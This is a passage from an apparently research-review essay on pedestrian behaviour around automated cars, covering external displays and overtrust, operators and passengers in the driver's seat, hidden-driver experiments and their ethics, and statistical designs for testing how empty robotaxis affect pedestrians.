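Participants knew what the light meant. They saw it 18 times in the first 36 trials, and the car stopped every time. In trial 37, the light came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car continued at 30 mph. Kaleefathullah and colleagues found that 35% of participants were on the road as it passed (the thesis gives about 30%). The car took 2.8 seconds to arrive, and crossing the lane at 1.4 metres per second takes 3 seconds, so even someone who stepped off the kerb the moment the light came on would not have crossed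 in time.

Trust dropped to about 2 out of 10 immediately after the first failure but largely recovered over the next trials. In trial 50 the light failed again. Nobody in the early-light group was on the road, but five people in the late-light group were, and all five had also walked out the first time. Most people, but not everyone, had learned from the first failure to check that the car was slowing.

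The 35% is not an estimate of what would happen on a street. The light had been completely reliable until then, and without it the car stopped only a third of the time, so participants had good reason to rely on it. They also knew that the car couldn't hurt them. But the figure leaves out several people who had repeatedly walked in front of cars that were not yielding. One of them, according to Kaleefathullah, said he always expects an automated vehicle to stop for him. Excluding him makes sense in a test of the light, but it also removes a clear case of overtrust.

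A display can mislead people in this way even when it is working properly. The researchers point out that a car may light up because it is about to stop for someone further down the road. The signal is then correct for that person but wrong for anyone who steps out before the car gets there.

### "Walk" in one lane and "Stop" in the next

A second lane of traffic creates a similar problem. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) had 45 people cross a virtual street with two lanes of automated cars. The cars moved at 14.4 km/h, four seconds apart. In every trial, the cars in one lane yielded and those in the other did not. Some cars displayed advice ("Walk" or "Stop"), some displayed what they were doing ("Braking" or "Driving"), and some had no display.

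| Lanes with displays | Average wait before crossing | Average safety margin in the near lane |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11.7 s | 2.63 s |
| Near lane only | 7.6 to 8.9 s | 1.68 to 1.82 s |
| Far lane only | 9.1 to 9.5 s | 1.98 to 2.01 s |
| Both | 13.4 to 15.0 s | 1.21 to 1.91 s |

When only one lane had displays, people waited less time before crossing but cleared the near lane with less time to spare. With displays in both lanes, they waited longer than with no displays and still had smaller margins. These averages combine near-lane cars that yielded with ones that did not, and a small margin is less dangerous when the car is stopping. Even so, the averages show that a longer wait does not necessarily mean a more careful crossing.

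Ye and colleagues also measured how often a yielding car's display misled people about the other lane. People counted as misled if their wait and their time looking at the non-yielding cars were both unusually short. When only cars in the far lane had displays, 53% of people counted as misled about the near lane if the displays read "Walk", compared with 11% if they read "Braking".

These people may not have come close to being hit. Good displays speed up decisions, so the definition may also include people who decided quickly and correctly. The definition is still informative, because people misled about the near lane had about five times the odds of leaving a margin below 1.5 seconds there.

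Participants found the advice more useful and satisfying than the description of the car's motion, although "Walk" misled more of them in this situation. Pedestrians can easily take the word to cover the whole road when it applies to only one car. Large and colleagues avoided such invitations in Nottingham, citing the UK Highway Code, which tells drivers not to wave or flash their lights to invite pedestrians across at a zebra crossing.

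### How advocates of displays answer

According to Lyu and colleagues, De Winter and Dodou argue that displays can make encounters more efficient, show what a vehicle intends to do and help pedestrians accept automated vehicles. De Winter also worked on the experiment with the failing light, so a researcher can support displays and still be concerned about overtrust. Of these benefits, efficiency has the best support, since people decided about a second sooner in Lyu's videos and set off earlier in the Leeds simulator.

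Critics object that a pair of eyes on a car cannot address several pedestrians at once. Large and colleagues reply that few people make the same criticism of human drivers, who also have only one pair of eyes. The reply is fair, since a driver who waves someone into the path of a car in the next lane makes the same mistake as a display that reads "Walk". But this shared flaw is a reason to avoid copying the wave, and it does not justify having a display.

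To prevent overtrust, Kaleefathullah and colleagues recommend teaching pedestrians that a signal may be meant for somebody else. This would reduce the risk, but also the benefit. The display saves time because people set off before the car has visibly stopped, so if they learn to check the car's motion first, they lose part of the second they gained. A message that describes the car's braking and appears as braking begins seems the safest compromise, because pedestrians can check it against the car's motion.

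Manufacturers would also have to agree on a design. Lyu and colleagues cite their own earlier experiment, in which displays that differed from car to car seemed less clear, took up more attention and slowed people's decisions.

### What a longer wait costs

Extra waiting needs no new equipment, but it delays traffic. Suppose an automated car loses 8 seconds slowing down, waiting and moving off at a crossing. Other cars follow at 6-second intervals, and once the queue moves, each passes 2 seconds after the one ahead. The second car passes 10 seconds after the first would have, instead of 6, so it loses 4 seconds. The third isn't delayed, because it would have passed at 12 seconds anyway.

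The next table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time. The figures for braking and displays come from the Leeds simulator, Lyu's videos and the Nottingham street study, so combining them gives only a rough idea of how large the effects are.

| Change | Automated car loses | Second car loses | Third car loses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 s | 4.0 s | 0 s | 12.0 s |
| Car waits 2 s longer | 10.0 s | 6.0 s | 2.0 s | 18.0 s |
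| Car brakes from 43 m instead of 33 m | 8.7 s | 4.7 s | 0.7 s | 14.1 s |
| Display: pedestrian sets off 1.1 s sooner | 6.9 s | 2.9 s | 0 s | 9.8 s |
| Same display, but she takes 0.9 s longer to cross | 7.8 s | 3.8 s | 0 s | 11.6 s |

If a car waits two more seconds, it adds 6 seconds of delay in total, because the cars behind wait too. With 30 such stops an hour, that is 3 minutes of delay. An extra 0.40 seconds, the average that Gill and colleagues estimated for equal comfort, would raise the total per stop from 12 to 13.2 seconds. The extra 3.7 seconds they recommended to satisfy 85% of people would raise it to 23.1 seconds.

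A display could easily lose its advantage if people stare at it as they cross. In the last row, they set off a second sooner, but the car saves almost no time. The staring may fade as people get used to displays, and the row above would then be the better guide.

The timing of the wait also matters. A slow walker benefits from every second the car waits while she clears the lane, but people may not know why a car is standing still before anyone has stepped out. One participant in the experiment by Yue and colleagues thought a yielding vehicle without a display had broken down. A fixed extra wait also delays traffic when pedestrians don't need it, so a car that adjusts its wait to the person crossing would provide the same comfort with less delay.

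### When the person in front is not driving

Even when an automated vehicle brakes clearly and has a good display, a person in the front seat can still mislead pedestrians. A passenger may smile at a pedestrian when the car is about to drive on, or be asleep when it is about to stop.

Suppose a pedestrian thinks that an approaching car has a 50% chance of stopping. From experience, she expects a driver to look at her in 80% of cases when about to stop and in 40% of cases when not. (These numbers are invented.) If the driver looks at her, the chance of the car stopping becomes:

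0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 67%

A passenger is equally likely to look at a pedestrian whether or not the car is about to yield, so the true chance of yielding stays at 50% when he looks at her. If she mistakes him for the driver, she overestimates that chance by 17 percentage points. This mistake is most likely to matter when the car slows for something other than the pedestrian, such as a parked lorry, because in the videos by Onkhar and colleagues, a face that turned towards people just as the car began to brake reassured them.

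#### Lamps and labels

An automated-driving lamp lights up while software is driving, so that pedestrians know to disregard the person in the driver's seat. In December 2023, Mercedes-Benz got approval to use turquoise lamps in California and Nevada. Large and colleagues chose blue-green lights for their displays because a draft international standard recommended the colour.

Using turquoise for different messages could confuse pedestrians. In Nottingham, blue-green lights showed both that the car was in automated mode and that it was giving way. Lyu's pedestrian symbol and the paths projected by Yue's vehicles were cyan. Someone who has learned from one car that turquoise means "giving way" may step out in front of another whose turquoise lamp means only that it is in automated mode.

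A lamp also works only if people notice and understand it. In Nottingham, 17 of the 43 people waiting to cross noticed the display before deciding. If the same share noticed a lamp and half of them knew what it meant, it would inform about 20% of pedestrians. The Leeds team made its light band brighter because people in pilot tests sometimes missed it.

Tests of labels are not encouraging either. In Lyu and colleagues' videos, the label on the empty car barely affected when people crossed, but it made them look at the car more often. More than 65% of participants nevertheless called such labels important to their decisions. The label might be more useful on a car with someone in the driver's seat, where it would correct the impression that the person is driving, but the experiment did not include such a car. Labels may also encourage overtrust. Kaleefathullah and colleagues cite a study of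 a display that showed when a car was driving itself. Some pedestrians in that study worried that people would trust such cars too much and pay less attention.

#### Changing the interior

Removing the steering wheel makes little difference from the kerb, since pedestrians can barely see whether anyone is in the car until it is close. Moving or hiding the passenger would make more difference. Zoox's inward-facing seats still leave some passengers facing the pedestrian. In Tesla's Cybercab, dark glass in front of the left-hand seat would hide the passenger who appears to be driving, and the car has no driver who needs to see through it. Studies that hid real drivers behind tinted windscreens or mirror film were not designed to test whether hiding a passenger prevents mistakes by pedestrians.

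Dark glass won't work in a car with a safety operator, who has to see out. Automated cars in Britain usually had an operator when Large and colleagues published their preliminary report in 2023, because trials on public roads required a safety driver in the driver's seat.

#### Instructions to operators

Companies can change what operators do without altering the car, for example by telling them to keep their hands down and stay off their phones. The Highway Code's advice against waving people across applies even more strongly to an operator, because the car may move off despite the wave. A company could allow waving only while the operator holds the car on the brake. That would make the signal reliable, but it would interrupt the automated driving that the company wants to test.

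Operators have to watch pedestrians, so they cannot avoid looking at them. Their gaze shows that the back-up is paying attention, but in the invented example given earlier, this added only about one percentage point to the car's chance of stopping. A pedestrian who mistakes the operator for the driver will read far more into the same look.

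## Testing: what results with an operator on board can show

Until a company removes its operators, it learns about pedestrians mostly from cars with someone behind the wheel. Nuro tested its Lucid robotaxis for almost a year with an operator in the driver's seat, as Faisal reported in *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (2026). Before removing the operators, it ran large-scale simulations and drove the cars empty on a closed course in Las Vegas, in tests that included encounters with pedestrians.

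Engineers can test on a closed course whether a car stops for someone in its path. They learn little there about how a passer-by reacts to an empty driver's seat, because anyone who walks in front of the car presumably knows that it has no driver. Simulated pedestrians don't help with this either if engineers have modelled them on people who met cars with operators.

### How an operator can bias the data

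The software in an automated car learns from recorded encounters to predict whether a person at the kerb will step out. In an invented example, the recordings were made with an operator on board, and 60 of every 100 people who stood in a certain way at a crossing stepped out. If only 45 do so when the seat is empty, the car will lose time by slowing down for people who stay where they are. If 75 do so, the software will underestimate how many people step out, and the car may brake late. The bias is therefore most dangerous if pedestrians become bolder once the operator has gone.

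Operators also leave gaps in the data, because when one brakes, nobody learns whether the software would have yielded in time or what the pedestrian would have done next. Engineers can replay the encounter in a simulation, but they need a model to predict the pedestrian's next move, which they have to build largely from encounters in which nobody intervened. Operators presumably step in when an encounter turns awkward, which is when the company most needs to know what pedestrians do.

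Surveys of public trust have a similar problem. In a city where every automated car carries an operator, the ratings may partly reflect the operator's presence, and some residents may not realise they have encountered an automated car.

The direction of the bias depends on why pedestrians care about the person in the seat:

| Account | Likely change when the operator leaves | Share who cross first, estimated with operators | Trust, measured with operators |
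|---|---|---|---|
| Signals | More hesitation at close range | Too high | Too high |
| Back-up | More caution among people who know the car is automated | Too high | Too high |
| Social being | Less fear of annoying someone, but stares lose their force | Too high or too low | Too high or too low |
| Ordinary car | Bolder or more cautious, depending on beliefs about automated vehicles | Too high or too low | Largely trust in human drivers |

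In experiments on ordinary crossings, occupancy has had little effect on whether people cross, so this bias may be small most of the time. Much less is known about emergencies. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) reports that most studies cover normal crossing or its early stages. It also says that research lacks comparisons of how pedestrians respond to automated and human-driven vehicles, although several experiments have compared the two at ordinary crossings. A car's predictions most need to be accurate in the last seconds before a possible collision, when the evidence from ordinary crossings may not apply.

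### What each study varied

A staffed test car and an empty robotaxi may differ in occupancy, declared control (who or what is said to be driving), appearance and driving style. Comparing either with an ordinary car adds a fifth difference, actual control (who or what is really driving). The table shows which of these five differed between the conditions in the main studies.

| Study | Occupancy | Actual control | Declared control | Vehicle appearance | Driving style |
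|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rothenbücher and colleagues, Stanford | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Li and colleagues, Dutch streets | Yes | No | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Berge and colleagues, Delft cyclists | Yes | No | Between sessions | No | No |
| Large and colleagues, Nottingham | No | No | Perhaps | Yes | Not on purpose |
| Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues, Delft pedestrians | Only what the person did | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, partly by accident |
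| Nuñez Velasco and colleagues, virtual reality | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Lyu and colleagues, videos | Yes | No | On the empty car | Yes | Yes |
| Gill and colleagues, videos | No | No | Yes | Between clips | Between clips |
| Jayaraman and colleagues, virtual reality | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Chang and colleagues, robotaxi in China | No | No | No | No | No |
| Teoh and colleagues, crash records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

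The entry for Nottingham is "Perhaps" because the team lit a strip of lights above the windscreen to show that the car was in automated mode, and some pedestrians may have understood this. The row for China covers only the main test car, which always carried an operator, so any rise in trust there cannot be used to estimate trust in an empty car.

Actual control changed only in the crash records, where everything else changed too. No study in the table made any of the following comparisons, although each could have been the next step for one of the teams:

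| Untested comparison | Nearest study | What that study lacked |
|---|---|---|
| An attentive person or an empty seat, in a car labelled as automated | Lyu and colleagues | The label on the occupied car |
| An attentive or a distracted person, when people know that software is driving | Nuñez Velasco and colleagues | A statement that software was driving |
| Jerky driving on a street, with and without a visible driver | Rothenbücher and colleagues | A visible driver |
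| The same real software on the same streets, with and without an operator | Chang and colleagues | An empty front seat |

The Delft experiment with pedestrians came close to some of these. Its two ways of controlling the car, three sign conditions and three kinds of behaviour at the wheel make 18 combinations. Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues tested five, because more would have taken too long per participant. The "self-driving" signs appeared only with the man who avoided eye contact, never with the attentive one. Pedestrians see an attentive person in a labelled car when a company's operator is doing the job properly, so the experiment left out the most useful case for predicting what happens when the operator leaves.

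Combining results from different methods to fill such gaps is risky. *Comparison of methods to evaluate the influence of an automated vehicle's driving* (2020) describes an experiment that used four set-ups, including video, virtual reality and a real car with a hidden driver. The set-ups differed in how quickly and accurately people recognised what the car was going to do. Comparing an empty car in virtual reality with an occupied one on a street would therefore mix the effect of having someone in the car with the effect of using virtual reality.

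Researchers can also interview people who live among automated vehicles with no human operator on board, as Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues did with US residents for *It's just another car driving*. Interviews can reveal worries that a camera would miss, but people can't reliably report whether they waited half a second longer to cross.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no difference"

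Only 2 of the 67 people filmed at Stanford clearly avoided the car, which is 3%. The true rate could be a good deal higher or lower. A standard way to find the range is to ask which true rates would make a count of two reasonably likely. If *p* is the true rate, the upper limit is the value at which two or fewer avoiders would turn up in only 2.5% of studies of this size, and the lower limit is the value at which two or more would:

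```
Upper limit:  (1 − p)^67 + 67p(1 − p)^66 + 2,211p²(1 − p)^65 = 0.025   →   p ≈ 10.4%
Lower limit:  1 − (1 − p)^67 − 67p(1 − p)^66 = 0.025                   →   p ≈ 0.4%
```

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 0.4% to 10%. For the 49 people at the car park exit, where both people who avoided the car were, it runs from 0.5% to 14%. If 1% of people walk around any car that stops in front of them, the Stanford count is compatible both with an empty seat having no effect and with it making avoidance ten times as common. The calculation assumes that people decided independently, which is doubtful for friends walking together.

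A larger study with a visible driver for comparison could narrow this down. Suppose 90% of people cross in front of a car with an operator and 80% in front of the same car when it is empty. A study's power is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. With the usual 5% limit on false alarms, the number of people needed in each group is:

```
n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.85 × 0.15) + 0.84 × √(0.90 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.20)]² / 0.10²  ≈  199
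```

Here 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, 0.84 from the 80% power, and 0.85 is the average of the two crossing rates. Two groups of 33, roughly the Stanford sample split in half, would detect the same fall only about one time in five. The other four times, the result would be "no significant difference" even though one in ten pedestrians had made a different decision.

| Crossing rate with operator | Crossing rate with empty seat | People needed in each group |
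|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 199 |
| 90% | 85% | 686 |
| 90% | 88% | 3,841 |

The middle row also applies if the fall is ten points among pedestrians who notice the empty seat but only half notice it, since the average fall is then five points. Experiments need fewer people if each participant meets both kinds of car, because each then serves as their own comparison.

#### Testing for equivalence

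A company that wants to apply results from tests with an operator on board to empty cars needs evidence that the difference in pedestrians' responses is too small to matter. Equivalence testing can provide that evidence. Researchers first choose the largest difference they would ignore, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. They usually calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and conclude that the two conditions are equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the chosen limit in both directions.

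If the equivalence limit is five percentage points either way and 90% of people in each group cross, a study with 67 people per group gives a confidence interval for the difference of −8.5 to +8.5 percentage points. This interval extends beyond the limit, so the researchers have found no difference but have not established equivalence. They would need about 617 people per group to have an 80% chance of establishing it when the true rates are both 90%.

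In the Leeds experiment, for example, when the car kept going, the safety margin was 0.01 seconds smaller with an empty seat than with an attentive driver, with a standard error of 0.08 seconds. The 90% interval runs from 0.14 seconds smaller to 0.12 seconds larger. The result would pass with a limit of 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 30 km/h travels 1.7 metres, but fail with a limit of 0.1 seconds. Choosing the limit now that the result is known would be cheating. The published standard error, like others in the paper, may also be too small.

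A statistically significant difference can also mislead when its size is not reported. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *In a Simulation, Pedestrians Crossing the Road* (2022) summarizes the same experiment. According to its full title, pedestrians had a smaller safety margin when no driver was present, but the department doesn't give the size of the reduction, which was 0.08 seconds across all trials. A transport planner who read only the summary could easily conclude that empty cars endanger pedestrians, when an equivalence test with a sensible limit might have led to the opposite conclusion.

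### What a hidden driver can test

By hiding the driver, researchers can study reactions to a car that looks empty without waiting for software that is ready to drive alone. Large, Hallewell and colleagues write in *Ghost Busting* that one reason to use this method is that the requirement for a safety driver makes natural reactions to an empty car hard to study. However, the disguise also creates problems.

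#### Sight and driving style

The driver in Nottingham looked out through a slot in a false headrest, covered with semi-transparent black fabric. A colleague in the back seat helped to spot pedestrians, and the two talked constantly. Someone who can't see well is likely to drive more carefully, and pedestrians may respond to that care. If researchers compare reactions to the disguised driver with reactions to the same person in plain view, any difference may therefore be partly due to how the car was driven.

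The right-hand-drive car that Rothenbücher and colleagues proposed could avoid this problem. On a road where drivers normally sit on the left, researchers could keep the disguised driver on the right and alternate between seating an attentive fictive driver on the left and leaving that seat empty. The same person would drive in the same costume throughout, so only the visible occupancy would change.

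That design would still test a human's driving. The Nottingham team aimed to drive cautiously and gave way to everyone, but did not record the car's speed or braking. The driver may have braked harder when someone arrived late at the crossing. Without those records, no other team can reproduce the approaches exactly or check how closely they resembled a real automated car's. Results from a hidden driver therefore apply best to a robotaxi when both cars approach and stop in much the same way.

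#### Novelty and discovery

The disguise also works best for short studies. On the first day in Nottingham, a group of students walked up to the side of the car and noticed the driver's arms. Two others followed it to the car park where the team made its adjustments. From the second day, researchers at the roadside had to keep curious people away. Large and colleagues expect curiosity about such cars to fade with repeated exposure, but if a team drove the same car past the same students for six months, the students would probably discover the driver before the team could measure the change.

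Researchers may not always need to hide the human. *Only Trust a Hidden Wizard* (2024) reports a laboratory study in which people either watched a simulated vehicle that seemed to drive itself or saw a person steering it by remote control and had to imagine that it was automated. Trust ratings, acceptance ratings and crossing behaviour were similar in both conditions. According to the paper, simulated errors require caution because participants who can see the controller know who is responsible. Similar results don't prove that the two methods are equivalent, and a visible controller can't replace a hidden driver on a street, where nobody has told passers-by what to imagine.

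#### Deception and consent

Passers-by in these studies had not agreed to take part. At Stanford, researchers explained the purpose only to those who stopped to talk, so many others probably never learned that they had been in an experiment. The team analysed all the footage but showed it in meetings and publications only if the person filmed consented. In Nottingham, researchers at the roadside wore high-visibility jackets and explained the study in broad terms to people who asked, but had instructions not to reveal whether the car was really driverless.

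Ethics boards at both universities approved this. Their main justification must be that people were crossing a public road anyway, in front of a car whose driver was trying to stop. That argument is weaker for the second day at Stanford, when the driver deliberately started forward as people were about to cross. The Delft experiment used a closed road and 24 volunteers who had given written consent, but two ethics committees there still would not let them cross or even step off the kerb. The volunteers therefore had to signal their decisions with steps on the pavement, and 11 of the 19 whose answers were recorded said they were sometimes confused about when to step.

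Deception can also leave people with a false belief. A student who has crossed in front of the Nottingham car several times may conclude that driverless cars give way to everybody, when in fact a careful human in a seat costume was driving. Researchers could correct this by telling the people they interview, and by putting up signs at the crossing or sending a campus-wide email after the last run.

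### Removing operators in stages

Where companies already run empty cars, researchers can avoid the deception by studying a fleet as the company removes its operators. They could start with the split that GeekRadar reports between Lucid robotaxis in the Bay Area and those in Houston, but the two places differ in their streets and pedestrians. Tesla's gradual removal of monitors in Austin avoided that problem, but those monitors had started out in the passenger seat, so a study of them would not have shown the effect of a person in the driver's seat.

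When regulators allow a company to remove its operators, they could ask for better evidence of how pedestrians respond to an empty seat. None of the conditions that Electrek reports for Nuro's California permit covers this.

#### Assigning operators at random

The cleanest design compares cars with and without an operator, using only cars that the company and the regulator already consider fit to run without one. A random draw each morning determines which cars carry an operator. All the cars run the same software version, follow the same routes and have the same exterior. Nobody faces more risk than they would if the company removed every operator at once.

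Operators should follow fixed instructions about where to look and what to do with their hands. Researchers should keep encounters in which the operator takes over in the analysis and mark when the takeover happened. Dropping these encounters would remove the most difficult ones from the staffed group only. Cars with passengers in the back and an empty driver's seat need a separate category, because they may not affect pedestrians in the same way as empty cars.

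Pedestrians who meet the same car on the same day experience similar weather and traffic, so they provide less information than the same number of independent people. If each car meets 20 pedestrians a day at the chosen crossings and their behaviour has a correlation of 0.05, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. Each group then needs about 390 people instead of 199, or around 20 car-days with an operator and 20 without.

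#### Removing them area by area

Random daily assignment has a drawback, which is that pedestrians soon meet both kinds of car. Someone who saw an empty one yesterday may look harder at today's, even though it has an operator. A company may also refuse to put operators back once it has removed them. It can then remove them one area at a time, in an order decided by lot:

| Area | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–8 | Weeks 9–12 | Weeks 13–16 |
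|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Operator | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| B | Operator | Operator | Empty | Empty |
| C | Operator | Operator | Operator | Empty |

Suppose that people in area A take 1.0 seconds to start crossing in the first month and 1.3 seconds in the second, when the operator's seat is empty. In area B, which keeps its operators, the time rises from 1.1 to 1.2 seconds, so that rise must have another cause, such as darker evenings. If that cause affects both areas equally, the empty seat accounts for 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 seconds of the rise in area A. A real study would need more than three areas, because roadworks in one of them could produce a difference of that size.

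#### Choosing the measures beforehand

The researchers should publish their main measures and equivalence limits before the first operator leaves the vehicle. Good candidates for the measures are the time to start crossing, the safety margin and the share of people who cross first. Crashes are too rare to use as a main measure. A fleet with the same crash rate as the human drivers in the records that Teoh and colleagues analysed would drive about 12 million miles for each crash involving a pedestrian.

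The cars already track pedestrians to avoid them, so the company can supply most of the measurements from its own records. An outside team should do the analysis, because the company benefits from a finding of "no difference" and a small study can easily produce one. Anyone who codes the video by hand should see it with the windscreen masked, so that knowing who is in the car can't affect whether they judge a pedestrian to have hesitated.

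Interviewers should ask separately about trust in the software, the operator and the company. They should ask what people noticed before mentioning the driver's seat. They should also ask how often people have encountered automated vehicles.

To find out whether reactions fade, the team should return to the same crossings after one, three and six months. Removing operators from different areas at different times also helps. If people look longer because an empty seat is new to them, the longest looks should come in each area's first weeks without operators, whenever those weeks fall.
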